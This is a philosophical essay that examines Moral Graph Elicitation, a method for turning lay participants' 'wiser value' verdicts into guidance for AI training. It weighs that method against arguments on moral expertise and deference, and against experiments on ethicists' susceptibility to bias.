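# Moral expertise and whether lay participants can recognize wiser values

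## What participants decide when they call one value wiser

Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE) gathers values from members of the public and turns them into guidance for training AI systems. In its central task, a participant reads a short story about a person who used to choose by one value and now chooses by another, and says whether that person became wiser. The quality of these answers matters a good deal if a developer trains a chatbot on many of them. The task also raises the questions, debated by philosophers since Plato, of whether some people judge moral questions better than others and whether anyone should accept a moral judgment on someone else's word.

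Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman describe the procedure, and a trial of it on 500 Americans, in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). The Meaning Alignment Institute, which developed the method with a grant from OpenAI, called for participants on 20 September 2023 and published first results on 24 October. Its researchers ask who became wiser in order to look for the values that people move towards. They did not want a simple vote on values because people's values improve as they learn, and a vote or an average would settle on what Klingefjord and colleagues call the "fat middle of wisdom".

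### From a question to a values card

The procedure starts from a scenario, in this case a question to a chatbot where the right response is open to dispute. Participants in the trial picked one of three scenarios. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In the second, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old behave when he refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer. In the third, a user asks what weapons the January 6th rioters used.

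A chatbot running on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, asks the participant what ChatGPT should consider when it responds. Many people answer with a rule or a slogan, so the chatbot then asks what they paid attention to when making choices of their own, what good thing the rule protects, and what a person they admire would look for. In one published transcript, a participant first says that abortion is murder. After further questions, the participant describes being frightened by a pregnancy scare at college and relying on the Bible for guidance, and the chatbot writes this up under the title "Religious Adherence".

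The write-up, called a values card, describes one value by listing what a person attends to when choosing by it. The list includes only criteria that matter to the person for their own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with a dear friend will check that it is open and that it allows some intimacy, but only the intimacy reflects what the person cherishes. Cards are therefore narrower than the everyday names of values. "Honesty", for example, is divided into separate cards about matching claims to the evidence, watching for words that a listener could misread, and speaking in a way that feels true to oneself. In the trial, 97% of participants produced a card. Software compared each new card with those already collected and, if it found a match, offered the participant the existing card instead.

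A card can omit a condition that mattered to the participant. The participant in the transcript objected repeatedly that ChatGPT should encourage religious adherence only among Christians, because they considered other religions false, and accepted the card on that condition. But the card refers to the user's religious beliefs in general.

### From two cards to an arrow

GPT-4 then groups cards that might be more and less wise versions of each other, and writes a story for a pair of them. It does this in steps, following prompts to identify what both values are really about, what the person now understands about the earlier value, and how that understanding changes each item on the earlier card.

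The worked example comes from the parenting scenario, for the context "When motivation is an issue". One card, "Inspiring Discipline", lists role models, strategies for instilling discipline and the sense of achievement that disciplined action brings. The other, "Igniting Curiosity", lists moments when a person's eyes light up, signs of real interest, and chances to guide someone towards a passion. GPT-4 proposed that both are about achievement and personal growth. In the finished story, the narrator used to believe in routines and role models but often felt exhausted and uninspired. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy reading that took no discipline, and the narrator concludes that curiosity is the more enjoyable and lasting way to grow.

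Software selects three such stories that are close to the participant's own card. The participant reads each story and gives a wiser-than verdict of yes, no or not sure. Where a majority agrees that the person became wiser, the researchers draw an arrow from the earlier value to the later one. The values and arrows together form the moral graph.

*OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's first report on the trial, describes stricter tests than a bare majority. (DFT stands for Democratic Fine-Tuning, an earlier name for the project.) The team rejected an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if answers were spread too widely across the four options (wiser, less wise, a separate concern, and unsure). Of the 71 candidate arrows with enough votes to consider, the team removed only two because of disagreement about direction. The final graph in the later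 paper has 85 values and 100 arrows.

Those numbers are modest. Five hundred people reading three stories each give about 1,500 verdicts, or at most 15 per arrow on average. The true average is lower because some verdicts were on pairs that never became arrows. The median participant took 15 minutes to complete the whole process, including the interview. The sample matched the US population by age, sex and political affiliation, and most participants thought the resulting graph fair, but the study covered only one country and three questions. The work was also at an early stage, since the team had not yet finished training a model on a moral graph when the paper came out. In the funding proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord says the next step is to generate synthetic data for tuning an open model.

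### What "wiser" means here

Klingefjord and colleagues say that a person considers one value wiser than another, in a given context, if they think someone who has learned to choose by the wiser value no longer needs the other one there. The wiser value may clarify what was really important about the other one, an idea they take from the philosopher Charles Taylor. It may also balance the other value's concern against other things that matter, an idea they take from the philosopher Ruth Chang.

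The paper presents the move from discipline to curiosity as a clarification, in which the narrator wanted growth all along and has found a better way to it. It contrasts this with a move from igniting curiosity to fostering a healthy family environment. Participants found neither value better than the other, and the graph has no arrow between them. Someone who went from one to the other would have started caring about a different good, which the paper calls a "shift in focus".

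The definition appeals to anyone who wants to avoid settling ethics first, because it compares two values at a time, in one context, and needs no final principle such as maximizing pleasure. But it defines only what it is for a person to *consider* a value wiser, not what would make the person right. A majority can satisfy the definition and still be mistaken, if it is possible to be mistaken about this, so following the majority needs a separate argument.

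The task also differs from the definition. The definition concerns a person who has learned to live by the new value and can tell that the old one is now redundant. The participant usually has not done this, and judges a fictional narrator who has. In the astronomy story, the narrator is not even a parent dealing with a child. A reader could agree that this narrator became wiser and still think that a 10-year-old who never does his homework needs some routine. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that the story makes people more likely to judge wisdom in the intended sense but does not guarantee it. They also concede that nobody yet knows how much a convincing story can sway the verdict. The second concession seems more serious, because the prompts direct GPT-4 to make every transition read like a plausible gain.

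### Producing, recognizing, and knowing whom to ask

Coming up with a wise value, recognizing one when someone presents it, and identifying a person who judges wisely are three different abilities. MGE relies on all three at different points, and evidence that people have one is not evidence that they have the others.

Participants have to produce a value in the interview but only recognize one in the story, which is presumably easier, just as following the solution to a puzzle is easier than finding it. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) lists abilities involved in moral understanding, meaning a grasp of why a moral claim is true. The list starts with following someone else's explanation, then adds giving the explanation in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion in a similar but not identical case. A participant who says yes to the astronomy story has followed an explanation, but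 the answer does not show whether they could have offered it themselves or would notice a child for whom it fails.

MGE can work up to a point even if few people could have written good values, as long as enough people recognize them. This is largely the hope behind the design. However, a fluent but unsound explanation can be as easy to follow as a sound one.

Participants' choices also involve identifying a wise judge, though less visibly. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, a design post from before the trial, gives an example in which Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks Carla's is wiser than hers. The post suggests that it might be reasonable to count Alice as voting for Carla's value too, because Alice has endorsed Betty's judgment in this part of the graph and Betty "ought to know". The trial's method of ranking values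 relies on a similar inference.

Alice, however, only compared two cards. She may be right that Betty's card improves on her own without knowing how well Betty compares other cards, and a person can hold one good value but judge the alternatives poorly. The inference from Betty's card to her judgment might still work in practice if people who hold better values also tend to recognize better values. That is an empirical claim about judges, and Alice's comparison of two cards does not establish it.

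### Who would be deferring, and to what

Moral testimony is being told that something is right, wrong, better or worse. Hills calls it pure when it comes without reasons, as when a friend says only that it is wrong to eat animals. Pure moral deference means adopting a moral judgment only because someone else holds it, without grasping the reasons for it. Matheson (2017), in *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?*, defines deferring to someone about a claim as coming to believe it merely because you discover that they believe it.

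Taking advice differs from deferring, as an example in Sreenivasan's *A Plea for Moral Deference* (2015) shows. A man's poor cousin is coming to town for a job interview. The man's apartment is tiny, and he cannot tell whether generosity requires him to pay for a hotel. He asks Gina, whom he knows to be a model of generosity, and she says that a friend's couch would be fine. If he accepts this because Gina is reliable about such things, he defers. If she helps him see for himself why a hotel would be excessive, he takes advice. Sreenivasan adds a practical condition that someone must know the answer and the person asking must know who that is.

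By this standard, participants in MGE do not defer when they give a verdict. They read reasons, good or bad, in the story and make up their own minds. But the arrow leaves those reasons out and records only a context, two cards and which one people judged wiser. Anyone who relies on the arrow alone is like someone who has heard pure moral testimony from a crowd.

The developer is best placed to address this. Its staff can go back to the cards, stories and vote counts, and reject an arrow that looks wrong. They would be fully deferring only if they chose to accept the graph's results whatever they were, perhaps because they doubt their own right to choose values for everyone else.

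A trained model defers in a looser sense, if at all. Klingefjord and colleagues propose that human annotators or another language model score possible responses by how well they fit the top value for the context, and that training then push the model towards high-scoring responses. The model's behaviour comes to track the verdicts, whether or not anything in the model corresponds to accepting a judgment on trust. Either way, an error in the graph will carry over into the responses unless some other part of training corrects it.

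Users have the least access to the reasons behind a value. A parent who asks about homework gets a response shaped by "Igniting Curiosity" and may never learn that the card exists, although the designers want people to be able to look it up. Some evidence suggests that users follow such advice readily. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that ChatGPT's advice on a moral dilemma influenced users' judgments, and attributed the influence to the difficulty of the dilemma rather than to the chatbot's ability to argue. In the August 2026 talk *Skepticism about pure moral deference*, McGrath defends the view that pure deference leaves a person unable to do the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and applies this view to artificial moral advisors.

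Each of these parties can give the verdicts some weight without obeying them. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues for adding an authoritative AI system's output to one's own reasons rather than letting it replace them. A developer could likewise treat an arrow as one consideration among several, with its weight depending on how good the judges are.

According to *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers* (Lohmar, 2021), the core of moral expertise is being significantly more reliable than the average person in answering questions about which actions are right or wrong and which states of affairs are good. Lohmar notes that being better than average is not quite sufficient, because if most people did much worse than chance, someone who did only slightly worse than chance would beat them and still be no expert. An expert may be reliable about morality in general or only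 about one class of questions. *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents* (Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce) points out that people also use "moral expert" for someone who behaves better than others, and argues that a person can have either kind of competence without the other. For MGE the relevant kind is judgment, since the procedure collects participants' verdicts and no information about how they live.

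Whether the developer, or anyone later in the process, should defer to the verdicts is a separate question from whether some judges, such as trained ethicists or people who have faced the situation themselves, should count for more than others. Lohmar observes that someone who has identified a moral expert might still treat the expert's belief as further evidence to weigh alongside their own, instead of adopting it. Conversely, a developer might defer to the 500 precisely because every verdict counted the same.

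## The case for trusting ordinary participants

A developer who uses the 500 participants' verdicts as guidance needs some reason to think those verdicts tend to be right. Klingefjord and colleagues provide part of that reason through the philosophy they draw on and the results of their trial, and writers on moral expertise provide more. The combined argument is that people can tell when a change of values is an improvement without sharing a moral theory, that they can do this even for values they would never have thought of, and that this ability is common.

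### Improvement without an agreed standard

In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, Taylor (1989) argues, against a common view, that reason can often settle a moral dispute even when the two sides share no standard. It can be enough to show that moving from one view to the other is a gain, whatever the final truth turns out to be. Taylor takes a test for this from Alasdair MacIntyre. There should be a convincing account of the move as an advance in understanding, and no similarly plausible account of the reverse move as an advance.

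The test comes from the history of science. Aristotelian physicists held that nothing moves unless something keeps moving it, so they struggled to explain why a cannonball flies on after leaving the cannon. Theories of inertia solved this problem by treating steady motion as needing no explanation. They also explained why the earlier physicists had got stuck. Nobody can tell an equally good story in which a follower of Galileo learns something by becoming an Aristotelian.

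Taylor thinks that in everyday moral life, people usually trust a new view because they notice that the change of mind removed a confusion or contradiction, or took in something relevant that they had ignored. His example is Pete, who screams at his parents, bullies his younger siblings and feels constantly cheated. Pete realizes he has been half assuming that the eldest child is owed more. He would never have defended that principle, and he drops it once he recognizes it. He is confident that he has grown because he knows how the change came about.

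Charles Taylor's account of moral reasoning suits Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE) well. Klingefjord and colleagues borrow the phrase "epistemic gain" from his book *Sources of the Self*, and an arrow in the moral graph represents the kind of claim he defends. It marks one value as wiser than another but leaves open that a third will turn out better than both. It is disputable whether the method is neutral between moral theories.

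Taylor accepts that this approach may not settle every dispute. He thinks reason may be powerless between people from very different cultures. Abortion, one of the trial's three scenarios, is his first example of a dispute in which neither side seems able to persuade the other.

### Knowing which value comes first

Some conflicts involve no mistake. Honesty and tact both matter, and a person who has learned when to put one ahead of the other still values both. For these cases the designers rely on *All Things Considered* (Chang 2004), in which Chang asks what makes one option better overall when it is better in one way and worse in another. Chang answers that a more comprehensive value has both considerations as parts and determines how much each counts in the circumstances.

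The clearest example is a hiring committee choosing between two philosophers, one quite original but with little feel for history, the other unoriginal but slightly better on history. The committee should hire the first, because philosophical talent includes both qualities and originality counts for more in a case like this. Chang thinks many comprehensive values, unlike philosophical talent, have no name. Nearly everyone can see that saving a drowning baby matters more than keeping expensive shoes dry, but there is no ordinary word for the value that includes both.

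Chang, in *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being*, adds that people can resolve such conflicts rationally without appealing to the comprehensive value. This supports trusting lay judges, since a participant might weigh honesty against tact correctly without being able to say what the weighing depends on. However, on Chang's account a resolution is rational partly because of the comprehensive value, not because the person, or most people, arrived at it, so the majority could still be mistaken.

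Philosophers disagree about whether comprehensive values exist. Okapal criticizes Chang's arguments for them in *Problematic Arguments For Comprehensive Values*. This dispute probably does little harm to MGE, because the procedure requires participants to be able to weigh values against each other but does not depend on any particular account of how the weights arise.

The arrows are also hard to fit to the theory. In its first report, the Meaning Alignment Institute says it uses the wiser-than verdict as a proxy for agreement that the new value is more comprehensive. But in the astronomy story, curiosity replaces discipline. A value that included both would help a parent decide when a child needs a routine and when to leave the child alone with a telescope. "Igniting Curiosity" does not help with that decision, so a participant who says yes to the story has not agreed to anything Chang would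 call more comprehensive.

### Recognizing what one could not have written

People might recognize a wise value that they could not have written themselves. In its design post, the Meaning Alignment Institute imagines a doctor with an exceptional bedside manner, who may have the best ideas about advising patients in difficult situations. Other people would probably not have thought of the doctor's value, but the designers expect that those who read the card describing it will see that it is wiser than what they would have done.

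This is plausible, though for a reason the post does not give. Most adults have been patients, so someone who would never think to ask a frightened person what they already understand may well remember a doctor who asked, or one who did not. Likewise, everyone who judges the parenting cards was once a child. Many people are competent to judge values about how to treat others, because those on the receiving end know something about them too. Taylor's account also supports trusting participants, because when an argument works by pointing out a neglected consideration, the listener only has to see that it matters once someone has mentioned it.

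Participants are probably worse at recognizing a wiser value when its merit shows only later, or only to someone in the role. A doctor who refuses to offer comforting guesses can seem cold to anyone who has not seen false reassurance cause harm. A participant comparing two cards might then wrongly choose the one that sounds kinder.

In the trial, Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants a mixture of cards, some written for the scenario the participant had picked and some for the other two, and asked which would be wise to apply. Participants chose cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from the others 38.3% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that the values carry over to new situations, but we would also expect this result if people approve of agreeable cards without thinking much about the situation. The figures are consistent with both explanations,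 and equal rates are less surprising because the software had picked cards similar in theme to the participant's own. The result does not support the idea that participants are good at spotting which value fits which context.

### Moral judgment as a common skill

Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley (2014), in *Rethinking Moral Expertise*, argue that a skill can count as expertise even if nearly everyone in a community has it. Philosophers who discuss moral expertise usually assume that an expert must know something most people do not. The paper draws on the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, who link expertise to tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that people use without spelling it out. High-energy physicists have a great deal of it, but so do people who cycle in traffic or speak their native language.

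On this view, moral expertise lies in exercising judgment rather than knowing moral facts, and people with no philosophical training can have it. Priaulx and colleagues discuss two philosophers whose arguments support a similar conclusion, though one, David Archard, denies that universal expertise makes sense. Archard argues that moral philosophers are committed to some version of common-sense morality, which ordinary people know and use every day. Christopher Cowley argues that educated lay people are familiar with the main considerations for and against euthanasia, and that philosophers rely on intuition, like everyone else, when they decide which considerations outweigh the others.

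The comparison with language makes the position attractive. A native speaker can hear that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the rule, and we trust that judgment without requiring training in linguistics. If moral judgment is like this, an ordinary participant's inability to defend a verdict is only weak evidence that the verdict is wrong.

But the comparison with language fails at an important point. Competent speakers can hardly all be wrong about their language, because their usage largely determines what is correct, but whole communities do seem to have been wrong about morality. Taylor mentions the torture and execution of a parricide in the mid-18th century, an event it is hard to imagine modern parents taking their children to see. The people who went to such events presumably knew the morality of their day as well as people now know theirs. Shared competence is therefore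 a good reason to trust people on questions where the common morality of their time is sound, but a weaker one on questions chosen because people dispute them, as the trial's three scenarios were.

The argument also does not show that everyone judges equally well. Priaulx and colleagues accept that philosophers have specialist skills, such as analysing moral arguments. Similarly, some native speakers of a language are better editors than others.

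### How much the participants agreed

The trial's results seem at first to confirm this. Klingefjord and colleagues found only one small cycle in the moral graph. A cycle occurs when, for example, people judge B wiser than A, C wiser than B, and A wiser than C. The designers had predicted that cycles would appear if groups used the procedure to fight for their own interests, because opposing groups would rank the same values in opposite orders. Finding only one cycle is some evidence that groups did not use the procedure this way.

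The lack of cycles is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the graph is sparse. With 85 values and 100 arrows, each value has only 2.4 arrows on average, and a cycle can form only where arrows connect values in a closed loop. Even where three values form a triangle, randomly pointed arrows would make a cycle only a quarter of the time. The team had also discarded contested arrows, so the final graph omits some of the conflict that might have produced cycles.

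Unresolvable disagreement was also rare. The researchers omitted a conflict from the graph about 4% of the time. They explain that most apparent conflicts disappear earlier, because one side had offered a slogan, because the values belong to different contexts, or because both sides accept a third value that balances the two. The first report describes many cases in which a Republican and a Democrat began with different values and both judged the same third value wiser. This is probably the most encouraging result in the trial. But the 4% counts only the conflicts that remained after a chatbot had spent several minutes turning positions into values that other people could relate to. The first report also acknowledges that people can agree on how ChatGPT should respond to a question about abortion while disagreeing completely about abortion.

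The best-known figure is 89%, and Klingefjord and colleagues describe it in two ways. In the main text, they say that they showed participants their own value beside two neighbours in the final graph, one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. They then asked whether the participant's value had ended up in a fair position, and 89% agreed that it had. In an appendix, they say that they asked people with a "less wise" value whether they endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, and that in 89% of cases they did. The appendix cites the main text for this figure, but the main text reports only the question about fairness. (The 89.1% who felt well represented by the process is a separate result.)

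The claim that participants found the ranking fair is weaker than the claim that they agreed a higher-ranked value was wiser than their own. A candidate can think an election was fair and still believe that the voters chose the wrong person. Likewise, a participant who sees their value ranked above one card and below another may find the placement reasonable without wanting to give the value up. The stronger claim would matter a good deal, because it would mean that people had compared a value they held with one that strangers preferred, and had come to share the strangers' view. In the appendix's example, a devout participant's card was "Religious Adherence". The winning card in that part of the graph, "Faith-anchored personal growth", stresses personal conscience and the individual's own relationship with their faith, which is a rather different outlook. It would be impressive if most people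 in this position had accepted such a change. But as the main text describes the question, the trial shows only that they did not object to the ranking.

### Judging a stranger's change of mind

Even if the 89% figure were well supported, Taylor's argument would not fully apply to the task that participants perform. Pete can tell that he has grown because he remembers his old resentment and now sees what it was based on. Participants in MGE have no such memory and must judge from a paragraph about someone else.

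Taylor notices that his examples are all biographical, and extends them to conversation. A parent or social worker who talks to Pete before he changes can offer him an interpretation of his feelings that shows they are confused. But the interpretation succeeds only if Pete accepts it, and then he has gone through the change himself and can vouch for it. The MGE participant is more like a neighbour who hears about the family afterwards than like Pete or the social worker.

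Klingefjord and colleagues reply that participants can endorse and evaluate moral reasoning "without having lived through it themselves". This is surely true of people in general. Friends often judge each other's changes of heart, and outsiders sometimes judge a change better than the person who went through it. People who join a cult, for example, often feel they have finally understood what matters, while their relatives see more clearly what has happened. So the lack of first-hand experience does not disqualify participants. However, the designers' evidence that participants can judge well is mainly that they converged on which values were wiser, which could happen even if they were mistaken.

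Two further differences seem harder to answer. One is that Pete's siblings could confirm or deny that he was confused, whereas the narrator of a GPT-4 story is invented, so there is no real confusion to check. A participant can judge only whether the change would be a gain if it happened as told, and has to guess whether real changes from one value to the other usually happen that way.

The other difference is that an arrow does not record how someone reached the new view. In another of Taylor's examples, Joe is unsure whether he loves Anne because he also resents her and assumes that nobody can feel both. When he sees that the two feelings are compatible, he becomes certain that he loves her, and rightly trusts the new view. His change is a gain because it came from correcting a mistake, and someone whose doubts had a better basis would gain nothing by copying him. Similarly, the astronomy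 story may help a parent who believes in discipline out of confusion, but not one whose belief comes from raising three children.

### Agreement on stories written to persuade

One of the prompts used to generate each story asks GPT-4 what was clarified about the first value, which assumes that something was. Klingefjord and colleagues build in this improvement deliberately because they want participants to judge that kind of change rather than pick the value they prefer. As a result, a participant's yes may mean little more than that the story is coherent.

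How strongly a participant's approval suggests that a change is good depends on how often people would also approve a bad change presented in the same way. Suppose participants approve 80% of good changes and 70% of bad ones. A single approval then raises the odds that the change is good by a factor of only 8/7. Adding more people helps if their errors are independent. Fifteen judges who are each right 60% of the time would produce a correct majority about 79% of the time. But people who have all read the same persuasive paragraph are likely to make the same mistakes.

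Participants evidently drew some distinctions, since they did not rank curiosity against a healthy family environment. The designers suggest replacing the generated stories with real ones from users' conversations, so that the narrator would at least be someone who had lived the story. Experiments on how much a story can sway people would also help.

The most direct check, based on Taylor's own test, is to write the story backwards. A narrator who used to follow curiosity from one hobby to the next, and never finished anything, might start practicing piano for an hour a day and discover that they had always wanted to become good at something. That seems about as convincing as the astronomy story. If most participants accepted both, then by Taylor's standard neither change would count as a gain, and the arrow from discipline to curiosity should be removed. Klingefjord and colleagues report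 no test of this kind. The Institute's first report does set a related condition for when a superintelligent AI proposes new values. The AI must not be able to produce reasoning that "sounds good" for any change it chooses. It would make sense to hold GPT-4 to the same condition.

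## The case for giving trained ethicists more weight

Philosophy students pick up the habit of telling a story backwards to see if it still persuades, and most of the 500 participants in the MGE trial probably took few philosophy classes, if any. An ethicist might also notice that the astronomy story doesn't cover a child who is curious only about computer games. If ethicists notice such things more often than other people do, a developer has some reason to give their verdicts more weight, or to ask only them.

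### Singer on thinking a question through

In *Moral Experts* (1972), Singer made the best-known argument that ethicists make better moral judgments. At the time, many leading philosophers denied having this advantage. A. J. Ayer, who thought moral judgments express attitudes and cannot be true or false, called it silly and presumptuous for a philosopher to pose as "the champion of virtue". C. D. Broad wrote that moral philosophers have no special information about right and wrong.

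Singer argues that working out what to do is difficult, and that some people are better placed to do it than others. Gilbert Ryle had suggested that knowing right from wrong is mostly a matter of caring about it, so an honest person is not a kind of expert. Singer replies that this is plausible only when honesty is simple. In his example, a rich man overpays someone, who has to choose between pointing out the mistake and donating the extra to fight famine. Someone can care a great deal about doing right and still get this wrong.

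Singer's main example is whether to eat meat. A person deciding this needs to know how much animals can suffer, how farmers raise and slaughter them, and how a vegetarian diet affects human health and the food supply. They must then pick out the facts that matter, combine them with their moral views, and allow for the possibility that their liking for meat is biasing them. Singer concludes that someone who is familiar with moral concepts and arguments and has ample time can be expected to reach a soundly based conclusion more often than someone who lacks both. *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism* (Singer, 2015), a lecture that looks back on the article, repeats its claim that philosophers' grasp of concepts protects them from confusions that can derail a moral argument.

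This seems right, but a "soundly based" conclusion can still be false if the moral views behind it are wrong. Also, only some of these advantages come from training. A developer could give anyone information and time, and an ethicist who went through MGE in the median 15 minutes would have had neither. So Singer's argument supports listening to ethicists who have worked on the question much more than it supports doubling the weight of any ethicist in the sample.

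The argument is strongest for questions that depend on difficult theory. Jeff McMahan, a moral philosopher at Oxford, says in a post published by Oxford University Press (2016) that people with strong views on abortion who have never studied the underlying metaphysics and moral theory are making a mistake and should be much more sceptical of their own beliefs. But participants in the trial's abortion scenario were judging how a chatbot should respond to a frightened girl, and it is less clear that the metaphysics of moral status helps with that.

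### Lohmar on future selves

Many people dislike the idea that a stranger knows better than they do what is right, so Lohmar starts with someone they already trust: their future self. Suppose you have to decide whether to accept a morally dubious job. You look up facts, think about similar cases, wonder whether the salary is swaying you, and talk to friends. You do this because you expect it to improve your judgment, and afterwards you can usually point to something you had missed. Your future self is therefore a better judge of this question than you are now.

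Lohmar then argues that moral philosophers have the same advantage on moral questions generally, because they spend more time on these questions, as the future self does. They also have three advantages that Singer listed in 1982: skill in assessing arguments, clearer concepts and knowledge of moral theories. Lohmar imagines an average person who is wondering how much to give to charity, and turns her into a philosopher in stages. First she gets some of the best hours of her week to think about the question. When she runs out of ideas, she gains access to what others have written and the ability to evaluate it. Finally, she presents her view to people with the same preparation, who raise objections until she has a view that survives them. It would be odd to think that none of this had made her more reliable.

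MGE relies on a similar idea, since its participants judge whether a person's later outlook is wiser than their earlier one. But Lohmar's character has done a lot of work between the two, while the narrator of the astronomy story has only talked with a friend.

I trust my future self partly because she will start from my values and correct my mistakes about what they imply. A philosopher may start from quite different values. Someone who thinks that only consequences matter can reason carefully for 20 years and get steadily better at defending a mistake. Lohmar replies that philosophers' biases would matter only if they were peculiar to philosophers and strong enough to cancel the benefits of all that reflection. Lohmar thinks the most likely one is the tendency to look for support for what one already believes, but that other philosophers' objections should counteract it. That is reasonable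 where philosophers disagree, but less reassuring about assumptions that nearly all of them share.

If ethicists split evenly on a yes-or-no question, half of them are wrong, and picking one at random is no better than tossing a coin. Ethicists may still be more reliable than other people across moral questions as a whole, as Lohmar claims. But the questions a developer most wants help with are probably among those that divide them.

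### Archard on common-sense morality

Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, bases his objection to philosophers' moral expertise on their dependence on common-sense morality. If a theory implies that torturing people for fun is fine, philosophers reject the theory. It then seems strange for them to claim authority over the people whose convictions they use to test it. Archard does not think disagreement is the main difficulty, and he rejects three other popular objections: that nobody can clearly identify moral experts, that morality is not objective enough for expertise, and that ordinary people do not follow moral experts' advice.

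One reply is that experts in other fields also test their theories against evidence that anyone can gather. Everyone can see that an apple falls, and a theory of gravity that implied otherwise would be rejected, but physicists still know more about gravity than the rest of us. Similarly, ethicists can know better than other people about unclear cases even if their theories must fit common sense in the clear ones.

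Singer's work suggests another reply, that common-sense morality is too inconsistent to be the final authority. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, yet most do not condemn people who fail to save a child abroad at a similar cost. Likewise, people who hold that all human life is equally valuable, whatever its quality, often accept turning off the respirator of a patient who will never regain consciousness. Singer argues that their usual justifications depend on the quality-of-life judgments they claim to reject.

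An ethicist who exposes such a conflict has found something that most people missed. But the conflict does not show which belief to give up. Singer acknowledges that someone could avoid his conclusion about charity by accepting that it is fine to let the child in the pond drown. Hardly anyone will accept that, because common sense tells them it is obviously wrong. So I think Archard is right that ethicists depend on common morality, but wrong if he infers that they cannot improve on it. Gordon (2014), in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts! A Reply to David Archard*, also rejects the argument from common sense.

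Archard allows that philosophers may have limited expertise, because they alone can fully develop a set of moral judgments. Even so, he thinks they should not want others to defer to them, for reasons of autonomy and democracy.

### What makes a judge competent

Two older accounts describe better judges without requiring them to be philosophers. In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill asks how anyone could tell which of two pleasures is higher in quality. He answers that we should ask people who know both. If all or almost all of them clearly prefer one, and do not prefer it out of a sense of duty, it is the higher pleasure. If they disagree, the majority of them decides. A fool who prefers his own life to that of Socrates does not count, because he knows only one side of the comparison. (Mill also wanted educated people to have extra votes in elections, but that is a proposal about power.)

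Wiser-than verdicts are comparisons of this kind, so Mill's test is easy to apply to them. On the parenting question, it would select people who have tried both routines and following a child's curiosity. Some ethicists would pass, but many would not. One weakness of the test is that anyone using it can always get the answer they expect by disqualifying the judges who disagree. Mill knew that some people who have enjoyed poetry end up preferring drink, and he explained, perhaps correctly, that they had lost their capacity for the higher pleasure.

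John Rawls tried to avoid this in a 1951 paper, "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics". He describes "competent moral judges" by traits that one can specify without knowing which moral views are correct. They know what an average intelligent person knows about the world, look for reasons on both sides, keep an open mind, try to be aware of their own prejudices, and can imagine what other people's interests mean to them. Rawls wanted to find principles that would account for the considered judgments of such people. He did not require exceptional intelligence, because he thought normally intelligent people have moral insight too. Many of the 500 participants would presumably qualify. Rawls's account gives a developer a reason to screen out careless or closed-minded judges, but no particular reason to prefer those with doctorates.

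Bina and colleagues describe a recent "neo-Rawlsian" version by Owen Schaefer and Julian Savulescu, which is somewhat more favorable to philosophers. It lists six capacities: logical competence, understanding of concepts, knowledge of the relevant facts, openness to revision, empathic understanding, and avoidance of bias. Philosophical training helps with the first two, but it is harder to say whether it makes people more empathic or more willing to change their minds.

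*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of more than 4,000 philosophers by Bina and colleagues, found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise. Almost 40% thought that philosophers have better analytical skills in moral matters, and almost another 50% thought that they are also better at knowing what is right in particular cases. We would expect members of most professions to say something similar about themselves, but researchers can at least test bias avoidance without asking philosophers to rate themselves.

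### Testing ethicists for bias

The first large test varied the order in which people read moral puzzles. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can flip a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, the bystander can save the five only by pushing someone in front of the trolley. People are more likely to rate the two actions as equally good or bad if they read about the push first, because they then judge flipping the switch more harshly. The order should make no difference, whichever answer is correct.

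Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, found that the order in which people saw the push and switch versions of the trolley problem affected philosophers' judgments about as much as anyone else's. Among philosophers, 73% rated the two actions equally when the push came first and 54% when the switch came first. The figures were 71% and 55% for other academics, and 68% and 53% for non-academics. For philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics, they were 75% and 50%.

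The same researchers then looked for conditions under which expertise would help. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Besides trolley cases, participants read about disasters such as a disease expected to kill 800 people. They could choose a program that would save 200 for certain, or a gamble that had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save no one. Other participants read the same options described by how many people would die.

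The wording had a very large effect. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options mentioned deaths and 32% when they mentioned lives saved, so the odds of choosing it were 7.9 times as high. Among other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%, an odds ratio of 6.4. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

Encouraging the philosophers to reflect did not make them more consistent. The researchers told half the participants to consider how they might respond to other descriptions of the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, with a median of 98 seconds instead of 49 on the first trolley case, but the order effects were no smaller. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these problems, or among those who said their opinions were already stable. Among 99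 philosophy professors specializing in ethics, 56% rated the two trolley cases equally when the switch case came second and 26% when it came first. This shift was larger than other philosophers', but not significantly.

In the 2012 study, the order of the cases also affected whether philosophers later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. In the 2015 study, the order had no such effect. This suggests that ethicists' principles may be steadier than their reactions to cases, although the evidence is mixed.

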